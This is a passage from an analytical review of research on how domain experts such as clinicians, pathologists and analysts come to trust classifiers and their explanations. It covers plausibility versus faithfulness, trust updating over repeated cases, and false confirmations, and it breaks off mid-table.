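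These results suggest how to study experts, though they don't show how experts would behave. An analyst choosing between malware classifiers will probably compare two fairly good ones, rather than a good one and an absurd one. An experiment that includes only an obvious contrast can't show whether explanations help with the harder choice. Han and colleagues' heat maps had the same kind of obvious contrast, which may partly explain their large effects.

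### Are experts more sceptical to begin with?

Experts may respond strongly to plausible explanations and still trust classifiers less than others do. *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI* (Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf, 2022) reports an online experiment in which people with more domain expertise trusted an AI-based decision aid less. It concludes that explanations might be overrated for people with little expertise but are vital for those with a lot. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) summarizes the same experiment as showing that explanations raised experts' trust but not novices'. These findings are compatible, since experts may start with less trust and explanations may raise it because experts have knowledge to compare them with.

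Ford and Keane also describe an experiment by Dikmen and Burns in which non-experts made investment decisions with help from an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Participants who were given extra information about why each factor mattered made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the assistant's advice, and reported less trust in it. Since the assistant was faulty, their lower trust may have been better calibrated. Domain knowledge can therefore help people notice a system's errors, though it can also make them too ready to accept explanations that fit what they already know.

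Ford and Keane's own experiment suggests why knowledge helps. They showed 96 English speakers a classifier's readings of handwritten digits, with three similar examples as an explanation. Some digits were familiar Arabic numerals, and others were from Kannada, an Indian language. Participants took longer with the Kannada numerals and had more difficulty telling correct readings from mistakes. But in an earlier study that Ford and Keane describe, explanations influenced people's judgments even of familiar numerals. People who saw example-based explanations of misread Arabic numerals still recognized the mistakes but rated them as less wrong.

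### What clinicians say convinces them

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in intensive care in Australia. Twelve of the 14 associated trust with agreement between the system and their own mental model. One senior doctor preferred an explanation because "it fits with my ground truth".

Rahman and colleagues also showed the clinicians two cases in which a system had correctly predicted that a patient would deteriorate. For each case, two explanation methods gave different reasons or ranked the same reason differently. Most clinicians weren't troubled by the differences as long as the alert was right, and six said that accurate predictions mattered more to their trust than accurate explanations. That is sensible for someone who will examine the patient anyway, but a clinician who doesn't mind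 which of two conflicting explanations is faithful can't learn much from either about how the system works.

The design of these cases shows how easily a study can substitute plausibility for faithfulness. Rahman and colleagues chose cases in which the explanations varied in correctness, and noted whether each explanation's main factor matched the vital sign that triggered the alarm. But the system predicts alarms up to eight hours ahead, so it could have relied on a different early sign, and an explanation naming that sign would have looked wrong despite being faithful.

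Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, found similar preferences among five psychologists at a Danish online clinic. The psychologists tried a model that recommends one of four treatments from patients' questionnaires. They liked that it listed features for and against each recommendation, which resembled their own reasoning, and that it presented answers as the kind of questionnaire scores they already used. This familiar format was also informative, because the model combines the answers into such scores before making a prediction. The psychologists trusted the model only for low-risk uses, such as screening patients before an interview, and wanted continuing data on its performance.

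A person who likes one feature of a system may rate the rest of it more highly. Cabitza (2023) surveyed 44 cardiology residents and specialists who read electrocardiograms with AI support, and found that their trust, their opinion of the explanations, and their tendency to defer to the system were all correlated. Good explanations might have produced the trust, but doctors who already trusted the system might also have rated its explanations more generously. The interviews have the same weakness, since people don't always know what influenced them.

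### How large is the effect?

The estimates differ widely. In Han and colleagues' experiment, plausibility shifted doctors' trust by 28% to 45% of the scale's full range. Familiar features shifted the job counsellors' confidence by 1% to 7% of its range, and overlap between the dermatologists' reasons and the system's explained less than 1% of the variation in their trust. These figures measure different things, but they probably differ mainly because the explanations conflicted with the experts' knowledge to different degrees. A heat map over the wrong part of the chest is an obvious fault, while a dermatologist who chose two signs and sees the system name one of them has little reason to be alarmed.

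It is therefore fairly certain that experts trust a classifier more when its explanation is clearly plausible than when it is clearly implausible. When the explanation only partly matches what they know, as is common in practice, its plausibility probably has a small effect on trust, and whether they agree with the classifier's answer is likely to matter more.

Much less is known about faithfulness. Of these studies, only Han and colleagues' varied it separately from plausibility. That study had at most 22 experts in each group, and its faithfulness scores were either nearly perfect or nearly worthless. The results suggest that experts give faithfulness too little weight rather than ignore it. None of these studies tested how doctors would respond to a more realistic choice, such as one between a plausible heat map with a faithfulness score of 0.6 and a slightly odd one with a score of 0.8.

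## Does trust grow as confirmations accumulate?

Few studies have followed experts for weeks or months as they check a classifier's explanations, so there is little direct evidence on whether trust grows each time an explanation matches what they know. Most studies measure trust immediately after people use a system, as *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out. It describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time even though they recognized its imperfections. The findings suggest that transparency and consistency contributed, but they do not show whether it mattered if explanations matched what the professionals knew. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) is a long-running case study from medicine, but it follows the team developing a tool to predict cerebral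 palsy in infants, not clinicians who used one every day.

Some evidence comes from single sessions. *Painting the black box white* (2022) gives more detail on probably the same 44 electrocardiogram readers that Cabitza surveyed. Their ratings of the explanations correlated weakly with their initial trust in such systems (0.27, not significant) but strongly with their final trust (0.71). So the readers who liked the explanations probably weren't mostly those who had trusted AI from the start. But the explanations may not have produced the final trust, since good diagnoses could have raised both that trust and the ratings of the explanations.

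### A model of trust over repeated trials

Trust in automated systems generally rises when the system succeeds and falls when it fails. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) cites several experiments in which failures had a much stronger effect than successes. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) models this pattern by representing a person's trust as a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Each success adds wˢ to α, and each failure adds wᶠ to β. The distribution's average, α / (α + β), can serve as the person's level of trust.

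The table shows a made-up run in which α and β both start at 2, a success adds 1, and a failure adds 3.

| Stage | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| After ten successes | 12 | 2 | 86% |
| After one failure | 12 | 5 | 71% |
| After ten more successes | 22 | 5 | 81% |
| After another eight successes | 30 | 5 | 86% |

The failure lowers trust by 15 points, and it takes 18 successes to regain them. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), a study of driving automation, found a similar pattern. The first episode of poor performance caused the largest drop in trust, and people regained trust more slowly than they had first built it. However, no single pair of weights fits everyone. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) applied the same model to people who worked with an automated threat detector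 and found three distinct patterns of trust.

Under this rule, the first success raises trust by ten points and the tenth by only one, but an unbroken run of successes would eventually bring trust arbitrarily close to 100%. There is a limit to what repeated matches can prove when the explainer may be uninformative, so an expert who counted every matching explanation as a success would eventually have more trust than the matches justify.

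### Performance and agreement

The rule applies only if a person can tell a success from a failure. Experts who check explanations often don't learn whether the classifier's output was correct until much later, if at all, but they can always see whether the explanation agrees with what they know. Trust that grows with agreement can look just like trust that grows with performance until agreement and performance diverge.

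Two hypothetical radiologists both follow the rule in the table. One counts a success whenever later tests confirm the classifier's diagnosis, and the other whenever the heat map looks right. For the first 100 patients, 95% of the diagnoses are correct and 95% of the heat maps look right, so both radiologists reach a trust level of 85%. The hospital then starts using the classifier on a different group of patients. Its accuracy falls to 70%, but its heat maps look right as often as before. After another 100 patients, the first radiologist's trust has fallen to a warranted 61%, while the second's has risen slightly to an unwarranted 86%.

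Agreement between an expert and a classifier gives some information about the classifier's performance, at least when they agree on the answer. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) models people who get no feedback and judge an adviser by how often the adviser agrees with them. If two judges answer yes-or-no questions independently and are right with probabilities a₁ and a₂, they agree with probability a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). A radiologist who is right 90% of the time will agree with a classifier 74% of the time if it is 80% accurate, and 86% of the time if it is 95% accurate. That difference would be noticeable over a few hundred cases.

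For a radiologist who is right only 60% of the time, the corresponding figures are 56% and 59%. Agreement is therefore the weakest evidence about a classifier in the cases the expert finds hardest, where help may be most valuable. The formula also assumes that the expert and the classifier make mistakes independently, and it applies to answers, not explanations. An explanation can agree with expert knowledge even when the output is wrong, as with the errors of Guo and colleagues' PDF classifier.

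### Do first impressions last?

The Beta model bases trust on counts of successes and failures, so in the model their order does not affect a person's final level of trust. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) tested whether order affects real people's trust, and whether the effect is larger for those who know the subject.

The study had 116 participants, some with at least a year of university coursework in entomology and others with little or no knowledge of the subject. They reviewed 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a species label and a map of the image regions that had supposedly led to it. There was no working classifier. An entomologist on the research team had written the labels, 19 correct and 21 wrong, and highlighted the parts of each animal she would use to identify it. Some participants saw all the correct labels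 first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. They had to judge for themselves whether a label was right, and they rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

The order made no significant difference to the novices, who trusted the system throughout and greatly overestimated its accuracy. They mostly couldn't recognize the errors, so they didn't see the system get better or worse. The order did affect the experienced participants. Those who saw the correct labels first began with high trust, which fell when the errors appeared, and 21 of those 28 described this decline afterwards. Those who saw the wrong labels first began with low trust, which rose only slightly. Only eight of those 27 said their trust had increased, and 11 said they had never trusted the system. One noticed the improvement but had already given up on the system because its earlier mistakes "were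 too scandalous".

Nourani and colleagues report that average trust over the whole session was significantly higher among experienced participants who saw the correct labels first. An unbiased person would show the same difference, so it isn't evidence of a lasting first impression. Someone who kept track of the percentage of labels correct so far would average 80% over the eight ratings if the correct labels came first and 17% if the incorrect ones did.

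Participants' answers at the end of the session are more informative, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 photographs. Experienced participants who had seen the correct labels first still gave significantly higher estimates of the system's accuracy, so the order had distorted what they thought they had seen. The effect of order on a trust questionnaire they filled in at the same point was not quite significant (p = 0.055), so first impressions may also have affected their final trust, but this is less clear.

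The experiment was also extreme. Few experts would keep using a system that was wrong more than half the time, and real errors don't usually come in one block. Encouragingly, plausible explanations didn't stop the experienced participants from reacting to errors they could see. They lost trust even though the highlights were in sensible places throughout, including on the photographs with wrong labels.

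Early successes may make later errors harder to catch. According to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, another study by Nourani and colleagues found that people who met a system's strengths first made significantly more mistakes through relying on it. People who met its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated the system. (People can also come to think less of a system without seeing it perform any worse. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), those who gave a model feedback judged it less accurate than those who didn't.)

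This is another reason to worry about hand-picked examples. If developers introduce a malware classifier with a dozen outputs whose explanations all make sense, an analyst gets a favorable start like that of the participants who saw the correct labels first. The analyst may still notice an obvious error later, but might be slower to notice a subtle one.

### Does experience improve calibration?

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that people's trust matched a classifier's performance better as they gained experience with it, although the researchers had expected it to. In the study, 418 members of the British public each assessed the classifier's predictions for 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, they saw a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, and a heat map. They then rated their trust in the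 prediction and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for the best estimates.

However, the study gave participants little chance to learn, because they never found out which predictions were correct. A lay person who can't recognize melanoma and never learns the true diagnosis has almost nothing to calibrate their trust against. Ventura and colleagues also didn't report how calibration changed from case to case, because their statistical models didn't produce reliable estimates. The result is better read as inconclusive than as evidence that experience doesn't help.

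The study used five sets of 15 lesions, and the classifier did better on some sets than on others. The set that participants saw explained only 6.4% of the variation in their trust ratings, which suggests that they responded weakly to these differences. Ventura and colleagues suggest that participants did pick up on the differences, because the set explained about 31% of the variation in how far the ratings were from the classifier's performance. But that distance would have varied between sets even if every participant had given every prediction a trust rating of 70%, because the performance varied.

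An expert would have an advantage in such a study, since a dermatologist could recognize some wrong predictions without help. It is unknown whether this advantage is enough to improve calibration over hundreds of cases.

### When explanations change what the expert expects

Explanations may also seem more plausible over time because the expert has learned from them. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) examines what people learn from explanations and whether they retain it once the explanations are gone.

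In the first experiment, 607 laypeople decided whether to invest money with strangers who might not pay it back. They saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience and competitiveness. They made ten decisions by themselves, then 20 with the help of a model that predicted whether the borrower would repay, and then the original ten again without help. In the middle stage, about half of them also saw LIME explanations of the predictions.

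According to LIME, competitiveness counted strongly against repayment and patience counted in favor of it. Agreeableness, the trait participants had relied on most, hardly mattered. While the explanations were visible, participants gave more weight to competitiveness and patience and about 45% less to agreeableness. Once the explanations were gone, participants kept only the changes that supported their existing beliefs. The explanations had raised the weight of competitiveness by 149% and the weight of patience by 59%, but agreeableness was back to roughly its old importance.

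What participants retained from the explanations made their decisions worse. In the final stage, those who had seen explanations made the more profitable choice 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those who had seen only predictions. The first group had already been wary of very competitive borrowers, and the explanations made them too wary.

The second experiment tested 153 people from the German real estate industry. They estimated the price per square metre of apartments that differed only in their city, whether they had a balcony, and the share of Green Party voters in the district. Participants first stated how many euros they thought each feature added or subtracted, and how confident they were. They then priced eight apartments alone, with a model's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP values. Finally, they stated their beliefs again.

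Participants who saw only predictions changed their beliefs by an average of €165, almost the same as those who had no help. Those who saw SHAP values changed theirs by €299, mostly in the direction of the explanations.

Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming a belief if both had the same sign, for example if the participant believed that a balcony raised the price and the balcony's SHAP value was positive. The table gives the study's regression estimates of how much each €100 of SHAP value shifted participants' final beliefs.

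| Participant's confidence in the original belief | SHAP contradicted it | SHAP confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | €34 | €45 |
| High | €15 | €45 |

The difference in the first row is not significant. Confirming explanations influenced people about equally whether or not they were confident, so the asymmetry arose because confident people discounted explanations that contradicted them.

Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, arguing that a person who followed Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with their beliefs. That is true only if the person is sure how reliable the explanations are, as Pilgrim and colleagues show with the example of a source of unknown quality. An experienced estate agent may have had good reason to doubt a strange SHAP value. The laypeople in the first experiment are harder to defend, because they had very little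 evidence for their beliefs about strangers' traits.

Rational or not, this kind of learning can make later explanations look better. Suppose an agent believes that a balcony adds €200 per square metre, and SHAP values keep putting it at €600. If the agent moves 45% of the way towards the explanation, the belief becomes €380. The next explanation of €600 is €220 away from what the agent expects, instead of €400, and the one after that will seem closer still. The explanations now fit the agent's knowledge better because some of that knowledge came from the model, which hasn't improved. Bauer and colleagues didn't ask participants how plausible they found the explanations, so the claim that later ones look better is an inference from their results.

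Trust may speed up the process. In an earlier version of *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) divided the laypeople by how accurate they thought the predictions were. Those who put the accuracy at 75% or more adjusted their beliefs towards the explanations, while the others mostly didn't. If people learn more from explanations they trust, and trust explanations that match what they have learned, then trust and agreement could increase each other without any new evidence about performance. But even the trusting participants kept their belief in agreeableness, so the explanations would probably match people's beliefs best where people were already inclined to agree.

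The real estate professionals also applied what they had learned to a city where it might not hold. The model's explanations concerned Frankfurt and Cologne, two expensive western cities. Participants then priced an apartment in Chemnitz, a mid-sized eastern city with a very different market. When the district had few Green voters, those who had seen the explanations priced it at €3,140 on average, while those who had seen only predictions priced it at €5,141. A professional who has learned such a belief from one model might use it to judge a second, and approve of the second because its explanations match that belief.

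### Fewer checks, weaker evidence

Some clinicians expect to trust a system only after comparing it with their own judgment for a while. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 people who provide HIV care in South Carolina about a tool for predicting when treatment will stop controlling the virus. One was "inherently distrustful of AI" but might accept the tool after using it alongside their normal work. Many looked first for the two measurements they already relied on, viral load and CD4 immune cell count. Wu and colleagues conclude that building clinicians' trust requires gradual use and alignment with their reasoning.

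These interviews are evidence only of attitudes. The clinicians saw a mock-up with three invented patients and preset risk levels, so their trust had no time to grow or shrink. Clinicians could gather good evidence by using such a tool in parallel, writing down its predictions and comparing them with later blood tests. They wouldn't have to wait long, because the underlying model predicts only four months ahead. If they recorded only how often the tool agreed with them, they would again be measuring agreement, not accuracy.

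One clinician said they would probably open the explanation only if the predicted risk differed from their own impression. Nourani and colleagues similarly found that people tended to consult explanations when they noticed an error, but not necessarily when they thought the system was right. Checking only apparent errors saves time, but it misses cases in which a classifier reaches the expected answer through a shortcut. A clinician who works this way could see a hundred predictions that match their own impression without reading the explanation for any of them.

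People also check less carefully as a system proves reliable, which is known as automation complacency. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if a system rarely makes errors, and so miss the few it does make. It adds that they may look less closely at an output that supports what they already suspect. *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* (Khumalo and Alaqra, 2026) is an interview study with 19 participants. In it, people in cancer care associated AI use with overreliance and less critical review of the results. These are participants' impressions and don't measure how carefully anyone checked.

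Checking a reliable system less often can be a sensible use of time, but it is a mistake to count the unchecked cases as further confirmations. In the earlier example, a shortcut classifier still yields a match 30% of the time, so each properly examined match has a likelihood ratio of 3.3 if the explainer is informative. If the expert examines only one explanation in ten and glances at the rest, assuming they are fine, a shortcut classifier passes 93% of the time and the ratio for each apparent match falls to 1.08. Ten of these apparent matches together provide less evidence than one properly examined match.

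Complacency also delays the discovery of new faults. Suppose an update to the classifier introduces a shortcut that appears in 5% of explanations. An expert who examines every explanation will first see it after 20 cases on average, while an expert who examines one in ten will need about 200 and may trust the classifier more and more in the meantime.

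## What happens when the system agrees with an expert who is wrong?

When a classifier agrees with an expert and both are wrong, the result is a false confirmation. An expert who treats every agreement as a success will count these too. Rosenbacke's (2025) doctoral thesis about physicians, *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, includes false confirmation in a scheme of four situations adapted from Jussupow and colleagues. Each situation is "true" or "false" depending on whether the system is right, and a "confirmation" or "conflict" depending on whether it agrees with the doctor.

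Rosenbacke and two co-authors applied the scheme to Chanda and colleagues' data on skin lesions, and objected that the original paper's overall accuracy figures hid important errors. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) replied that the errors do matter, but argued that an error count means little unless one also knows how often the same situation ended well. They also added an error that the scheme had left out, in which a doctor who is right switches to a wrong answer even though the system agreed with the right one.

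Their full count covers 1,508 diagnoses by 109 clinicians, who first diagnosed each lesion alone and later saw the system's diagnosis with an explanation.

| Situation | Clinician's first diagnosis | System's diagnosis | Cases | Final diagnosis right | Final diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True confirmation | Right | Right | 853 | 795 | 58 |
| True conflict | Wrong | Right | 359 | 199 | 160 |
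| False conflict | Right | Wrong | 146 | 82 | 64 |
| False confirmation | Wrong | Wrong | 150 | 19 | 131 |

Wies and colleagues say that the error they added occurred in 3.9% of cases, although 58 out of 1,508 is 3.8%. They suggest that unrealistic explanations may have put the clinicians off. But the clinicians were also looking at each lesion again after several weeks, and people don't always reach the same answer when they look at a borderline mole twice. Nobody repeated the task without help, so there is no way to tell how many of the 58 would have switched anyway.

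Clinicians changed their diagnosis in 52% of cases where the system disagreed with them, but in only 8% of cases where it agreed. Keeping a diagnosis that the system agreed with was usually sensible, because those first diagnoses were right 85% of the time, compared with 66% for first diagnoses overall. When the system agreed with a wrong diagnosis, clinicians kept it in 131 of 150 cases. However, they couldn't tell from the agreement that anything was wrong, and it would have reassured an unbiased doctor too, so these unchanged diagnoses are weak evidence of confirmation bias.

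Rosenbacke counts false confirmations as a net accuracy loss of 9% in these data, which is misleading because the clinician has already made the mistake when the system agrees. The harm is a lost chance to notice it, whereas a false conflict can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The clinicians would probably have got most of the 131 cases wrong without the system, and their overall accuracy rose from 66% to 73% with it.

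### Who gains and who loses?

Rosenbacke reports that the 15 best clinicians became less accurate with the explained system, falling from 87.3% to 81.5%, while the 20 worst improved from 46.7% to 63.6%. Rosenbacke concludes that doctors who outperform the system should avoid relying on it. Wies and colleagues confirm that the best clinicians' errors rose from 26 to 38. But they reject the claim that the system "helped stamp out" true conflict errors among the worst clinicians, because this group still kept the wrong answer in half of those cases.

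Much of the pattern could be regression to the mean. The analysis identifies the best and worst clinicians by their first-round scores, each based on only about 14 lesions. A clinician who is right 75% of the time in the long run has a 28% chance of getting at least 12 of 14 right. Someone who scores that high by chance will probably do worse the next time, with or without the system. The figures are therefore a poor reason to tell good doctors to ignore the system.

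Rosenbacke also compared cases by the clinician's trust in the system's decision, rated from 1 to 10. In false confirmations, clinicians changed their diagnosis in 2.3% of cases when their trust was above 8 and in 50% when it was below 4. In conflicts, clinicians with high trust adopted the system's answer 85.7% of the time when it was right and 90.9% when it was wrong, so they were no more likely to reject bad advice than good advice. But the clinicians rated their trust in the same round in which they made their final diagnosis. Someone who has just rejected the system's answer is unlikely to report trusting it, so low trust may be a result of changing the diagnosis as well as a cause.

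### How common is false confirmation?

In Rosenbacke's own experiment, doctor and system were both wrong and the error stood in 26% of cases, a much higher rate than in the skin lesion data. Eleven doctors in Sweden assessed young children's risk of recurrent ear infections, first alone, then with a system's prediction, and finally with a SHAP explanation of it. The thesis reports 330 judgements, apparently counting the three stages separately, which would mean ten children per doctor. Almost nobody changed an answer that the system had supported, and one doctor thought it would be foolish to change anything "where I was right from the beginning".

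This rate says little about ordinary practice. Rosenbacke deliberately set the system's accuracy at 60% to see how doctors would handle bad advice, and told them to assume that it had passed rigorous validation. The doctors alone were right only half the time. In the skin lesion data, where the system was right 80% of the time, the rate was 8.7%. (The thesis gives 9% in one place and 6.7% in another, but the counts support the higher figure.)

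Those two rates come from observed decisions. A third figure, a range of 5% to 30% of diagnoses, comes from simulations in Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), *AI and XAI Second Opinion*. The thesis gives the formula:

false confirmation rate = (1 − system's accuracy) × (1 − doctor's accuracy)

If their errors were independent, a system that is right 80% of the time and a doctor who is right 75% of the time would both be wrong in 0.2 × 0.25 = 5% of cases. For both to be wrong in 30% of cases with a system that is right 60% of the time, the doctor would have to be wrong three-quarters of the time, which is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

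The formula assumes that the doctor and the system make mistakes independently. Wies and colleagues say this was true of their data because the clinicians made their first diagnoses without seeing the system's. But a clinician and a classifier can still find the same cases hard. By the reply's own counts, clinicians were wrong about 30% of the lesions that the system got right and 51% of those it got wrong. Both were wrong in 9.9% of cases, compared with the 6.6% expected if their mistakes were independent. The simulations could therefore be too optimistic for any given pair of accuracies, even though the top of their range assumes very poor doctors.

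The overlap matters for a debate about whether AI can replace a second doctor's opinion. As Rosenbacke and colleagues describe it, Kempt and Nagel would ask another doctor only if the system's answer differs significantly from the first doctor's, while Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion either way. Kempt and Nagel's rule would send a third of the skin lesion cases to another doctor, including 71% of those the clinicians got wrong. The other 29% would go unchecked because the system had made the same mistakes.

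A second doctor also needs to judge the case before seeing the system's output. Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), asked ten lung cancer specialists and ten other doctors to predict whether immunotherapy would control patients' disease. The doctors worked in pairs, one from each group, and each made ten predictions without the system, then made them again after seeing its prediction and a SHAP explanation. Agreement between the specialists and the others, measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.11 to 0.48. Accuracy rose only from 57% to 65%, so much of the new agreement probably came from seeing the same system's output. The specialists followed 72.2% of the system's incorrect suggestions, and the others followed 63.6%.

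### Do experts give more weight to advice that agrees with them?

A numerical estimate can show how far an expert moves towards a system's advice, which a yes-or-no diagnosis can't. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Doctors need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA.

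The participants estimated the percentages alone and then, after a two-week break, with help from a working AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made many mistakes on the others. Every estimate came with an explanation showing the tumour cell and the normal cell the model was most confident about, plus optional coloured dots on all the cells it had detected.

Rosbach and colleagues first analysed cases in which the participant's first and final estimates and the AI's estimate were all wrong in the same direction, and the final estimate was more than five percentage points off. The further the advice was from the participant's first estimate, the further the final estimate was from the advice, with a slope of 0.61. A person who always moved 39% of the way towards the advice would produce the same slope, ending up 6.1 points away from advice that differed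 from their first estimate by 10 points, and 24.4 points away from advice that differed by 40. On its own, the slope therefore doesn't show that participants preferred advice close to their own estimate.

Rosbach and colleagues recognized this problem and ran a second analysis to gauge how much weight the participant's first estimate and the AI's estimate each had in the final one. They compared cases in which the AI nearly shared the participant's mistake with cases in which its estimate was very different from the participant's.

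| | Advice within 15 points of the participant's first estimate | Advice more than 15 points away |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 78 | 139 |
| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight of the participant's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Average reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The 78 cases in the first column are false confirmations, 14% of the 560 estimates that participants made with the AI. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the AI triggered confirmation bias, because its estimate influenced participants more when it was close to their own.

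However, the two groups had different filters. Both contain only cases in which the participant's first and final estimates were more than five points off. In the close group, the AI also had to be wrong in the same direction, so participants who adopted its estimate remained in the data. The distant group had no such requirement, so if the AI was right, participants who adopted its estimate became right too and dropped out of the data.

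A made-up example shows how this could produce the result without any bias. Suppose the true figure is 40% and ten pathologists first estimate 70%. The AI estimates 60%, and five pathologists adopt its figure while the other five keep their own. All ten are still wrong, so all ten remain, and on average they have moved halfway to the advice. Now suppose the AI estimates 40% and the pathologists split the same way. The five who adopt its figure are right and drop out. The five who remain haven't moved, so the AI appears to have had no influence.

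The filter probably affected the real data less, since the AI was often wrong in the distant cases too, but it favours Rosbach and colleagues' conclusion. The weights in the close group are also hard to separate, because the two estimates are never more than 15 points apart. Average reliance, a simpler measure of how far participants moved towards the advice, differed much less between the groups.

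Even if the difference in weight is real, it might be reasonable. The AI did well on some images and badly on others, so an estimate 40 points away from an experienced pathologist's could mean that it had failed on that image. The participants still gave distant advice almost as much weight as their own first estimate.

The difference in confidence is more relevant to trust calibration. Participants were more confident in their wrong estimates when the AI nearly shared the mistake than when it gave a very different answer. This is understandable, because agreement usually suggests that an answer is right. Some images may also have looked easier than they were, which could have made participants confident regardless of the AI's advice. Comparing their confidence on the same images before and after the advice would help separate these explanations.

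Participants worked against a ten-second timer for half of the images, and each of these images blurred after 7.5 seconds. Rosbach and colleagues expected this to strengthen confirmation bias. Average reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, but the slope from the first analysis fell from 0.65 to 0.56. They suggest that automation bias may overshadow confirmation bias when people are rushed. But the slope falls whenever people move further towards the advice, whether or not it agrees with them, so the lower slope may just be another measure of the same increase in reliance. They would have had to repeat the second analysis to find out whether time pressure changed the preference for close advice.

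Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, report a similar preference in mental health care. They gave written patient cases and recommendations from a mock AI system to professionals and to psychology students who knew how to assess and triage patients. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their own initial diagnoses. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when the recommendations differed from their judgement.

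These results concern agreement in general, not only agreement on a wrong diagnosis. As with the pathologists, the preference may be reasonable. The self-described experts' scepticism would also be justified if they really were more accurate than the others.

### What do explanations add?

An explanation could in principle expose a false confirmation. If a dermatologist wrongly diagnoses melanoma and then sees that the system gave the same answer because of a ruler in the photograph, the dermatologist has a reason to look again. But if the same feature of the lesion led both to the wrong diagnosis, the explanation will highlight that feature and seem plausible.

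Most of the studies above can't show which happens more often. The pathologists saw an explanation with every prediction, as did the doctors who predicted responses to immunotherapy. Bashkirova and Krpan's results don't include a comparison of explained and unexplained recommendations. Only the ear infection and skin lesion studies showed people predictions first and explanations later.

In the ear infection study, explanations didn't help doctors notice that they and the system were both wrong. For the skin lesions, Wies and colleagues report the effect of explanations only for true conflicts, where clinicians' errors fell from 170 to 160 out of 359. They credit the explanations with this drop, but practice may also have helped.

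*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) also compared predictions with and without explanations. Twenty-three healthcare professionals, mostly doctors, decided whether to admit ten invented patients with cancer and COVID-19 to hospital. For the first five patients, participants saw a tool's recommendation and a severity score. For the other five, they also saw SHAP values and a chart comparing the patient's score with those of earlier patients. The explanations did not significantly change participants' trust in the tool, their satisfaction with it or their understanding of it.

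The researchers had planted one error in each set of five. The tool considers only the severity of COVID-19, so it recommended sending home two patients who needed admission for reasons related to their chemotherapy. Fifteen of the 23 participants followed the wrong recommendation when they saw only the score, and 11 did so when they also saw an explanation. The explanation may have helped, but the two patients had different problems and everyone saw them in the same order.

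Wysocki and colleagues also didn't record what participants would have decided without the tool, so their experiment shows that people followed bad advice but not whether the advice confirmed their own view. Someone who sent one of these patients home may have intended to do so anyway (a false confirmation) or may have given way to the tool (a false conflict).

The paper bases its concern about confirmation bias partly on how long decisions took.

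| Median decision time | Decision matched the recommendation | Decision went against it |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 48 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Score and explanation | 38 seconds | 84 seconds |

Participants may have agreed more quickly in the second set because the explanations reassured them, but they had also had more practice by then, and easy cases tend to produce both quick decisions and agreement. In the second set, 12 of the decisions against the recommendation, probably about half, concerned the patient with the planted error. That one case could partly explain why decisions against the recommendation took longer.

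Rosbach and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that clinicians used explanations to justify decisions they had already made. But Wysocki and colleagues attribute that finding to Bauer and colleagues, whose participants were not clinicians.

When the tool recommended what participants had already decided, 35% found its recommendation less reassuring with an explanation than without one, while 22% found it more reassuring. Wysocki and colleagues suggest that some explanations may have differed from the participants' assessments. When the tool and the expert are both wrong, such a difference may be the only sign that their shared answer needs rechecking.

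## What should follow when an explanation contradicts the expert?

A mismatch between an explanation and an expert's knowledge can be stronger evidence than a match. In the earlier X-ray example, a classifier with valid reasons produces a match in 90% of cases and a shortcut classifier does so in 30%, so mismatches occur in 10% and 70% of cases. A radiologist who starts from even odds should be 75% sure that the classifier's reasons are valid after one match, but only 12.5% sure after one mismatch. The drop is that large only if classifiers with valid reasons rarely produce mismatches. If the explainer is so erratic that they produce mismatches in 50% of cases, and the shortcut classifier's rate stays at 70%, one mismatch lowers the radiologist's confidence only to 42%.

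The radiologist therefore needs to find out what caused the mismatch.

| Cause | Example | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
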